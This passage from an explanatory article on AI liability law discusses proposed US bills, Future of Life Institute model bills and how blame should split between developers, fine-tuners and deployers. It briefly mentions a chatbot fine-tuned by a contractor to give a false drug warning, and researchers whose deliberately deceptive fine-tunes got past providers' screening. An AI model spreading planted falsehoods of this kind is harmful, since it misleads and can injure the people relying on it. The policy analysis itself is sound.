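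Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a separate draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025, which would instead shield developers from liability if they disclose information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, 2025). This would leave more of the responsibility with the businesses that use the models. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

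### Where scholars and campaigners would put liability

The simplest proposal is to hold the deployer liable, because it chose the use, profits from it and can test the assistant on the subjects that matter to its customers. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin give this view some support in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that design and use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. Under such standards, a deployer could not defend itself by saying that nobody meant its chatbot to lie. But the argument also applies to designers, so it does not by itself justify holding only the deployer liable.

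Another approach places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and it has influenced product liability since. The Future of Life Institute applies a version of it in a model AI bill, concluding that leading developers are best placed to prevent harm because they have almost exclusive access to design choices, training data and test results.

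This is convincing for a falsehood that was in the model from the start, but much less so for one that somebody added later. The contractor could prevent its lie at no cost by not writing it, and the pharmacy could search for it for about $1,400. The base model's developer has never seen the training examples and may not know that the pharmacy exists. For the same reason, a statute that treated "the developer" as one company would work badly. It could avoid this by counting whoever retrains a model as the developer of the new version.

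Joint liability spares the victim from working out who did what. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a second model bill, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the grounds that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure losses on that scale. According to a one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), each frontier developer in the chain would owe the victim the full amount. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

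A single stroke is very unlikely to count as a catastrophe, so the bill would not help the pharmacy's customer, but its reasoning applies on a smaller scale. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they do have too little reason to avoid it. This applies to anonymous uploaders and tiny contractors. Making a solvent company jointly liable gives victims someone to collect from and the company a reason to vet its partners. But this works only if the company can influence the wrongdoer. The pharmacy can inspect its contractor's files, while the base model's developer has no similar control over a stranger who downloads its model.

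A sensible division might therefore make the deployer pay for physical injuries without proof of fault, make everyone who knowingly took part jointly liable, and hold the base-model provider responsible only for what was in the model when it left the provider's control. EU law is already fairly close to this. Victims of small overcharges would still depend on regulators and consumer associations.

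### Whether liability would discourage open models

Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to fear broad liability, because they can't withdraw a released model or see what people do with it. In the Future of Life Institute's one-page summary, a developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version. A university or small company could hardly buy insurance against everything that strangers might do in that time, and so might decide not to publish.

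Stability AI made a similar objection to regulation in *Grassroots innovation in open models*, which it wrote while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It warned that the draft might unintentionally stifle open development, and argued that open models let researchers and developers decide how best to use them. Stability AI had an interest in the outcome because it released open models itself. But the benefits it describes are real, and openness also makes a hidden fine-tune easier to investigate.

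Supporters of liability can answer that the five-year rule covers only catastrophic harm that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. They can also argue that if the developer pays nothing, someone else, often the victim, bears the cost of releasing the model. This answer is fairly strong for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, where the release itself may create the danger, but weak for a false warning about one drug, which almost any language model can be trained to give.

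The Stuttgart researchers trained their deceptive models through OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services, so liability only for open release would not have covered those models. It would also miss the companies with the most control, since a provider that runs a fine-tuning service receives the false examples before training begins and can shut down the finished model. Screening would not catch everything, and the Stuttgart team's trivia evidently got through. But a court could reasonably expect more care from a company that handles the training files than from one that published a model and had no contact with the pharmacy.

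Holding developers liable for falsehoods they plant should discourage very little honest work, because they can avoid liability by not planting them. Accidental errors are harder to avoid, since a volunteer group may lack the money to test a model on thousands of drugs. The EU accounts for this by exempting non-commercial open-source software, which leaves the business that uses the model to pay for injuries.
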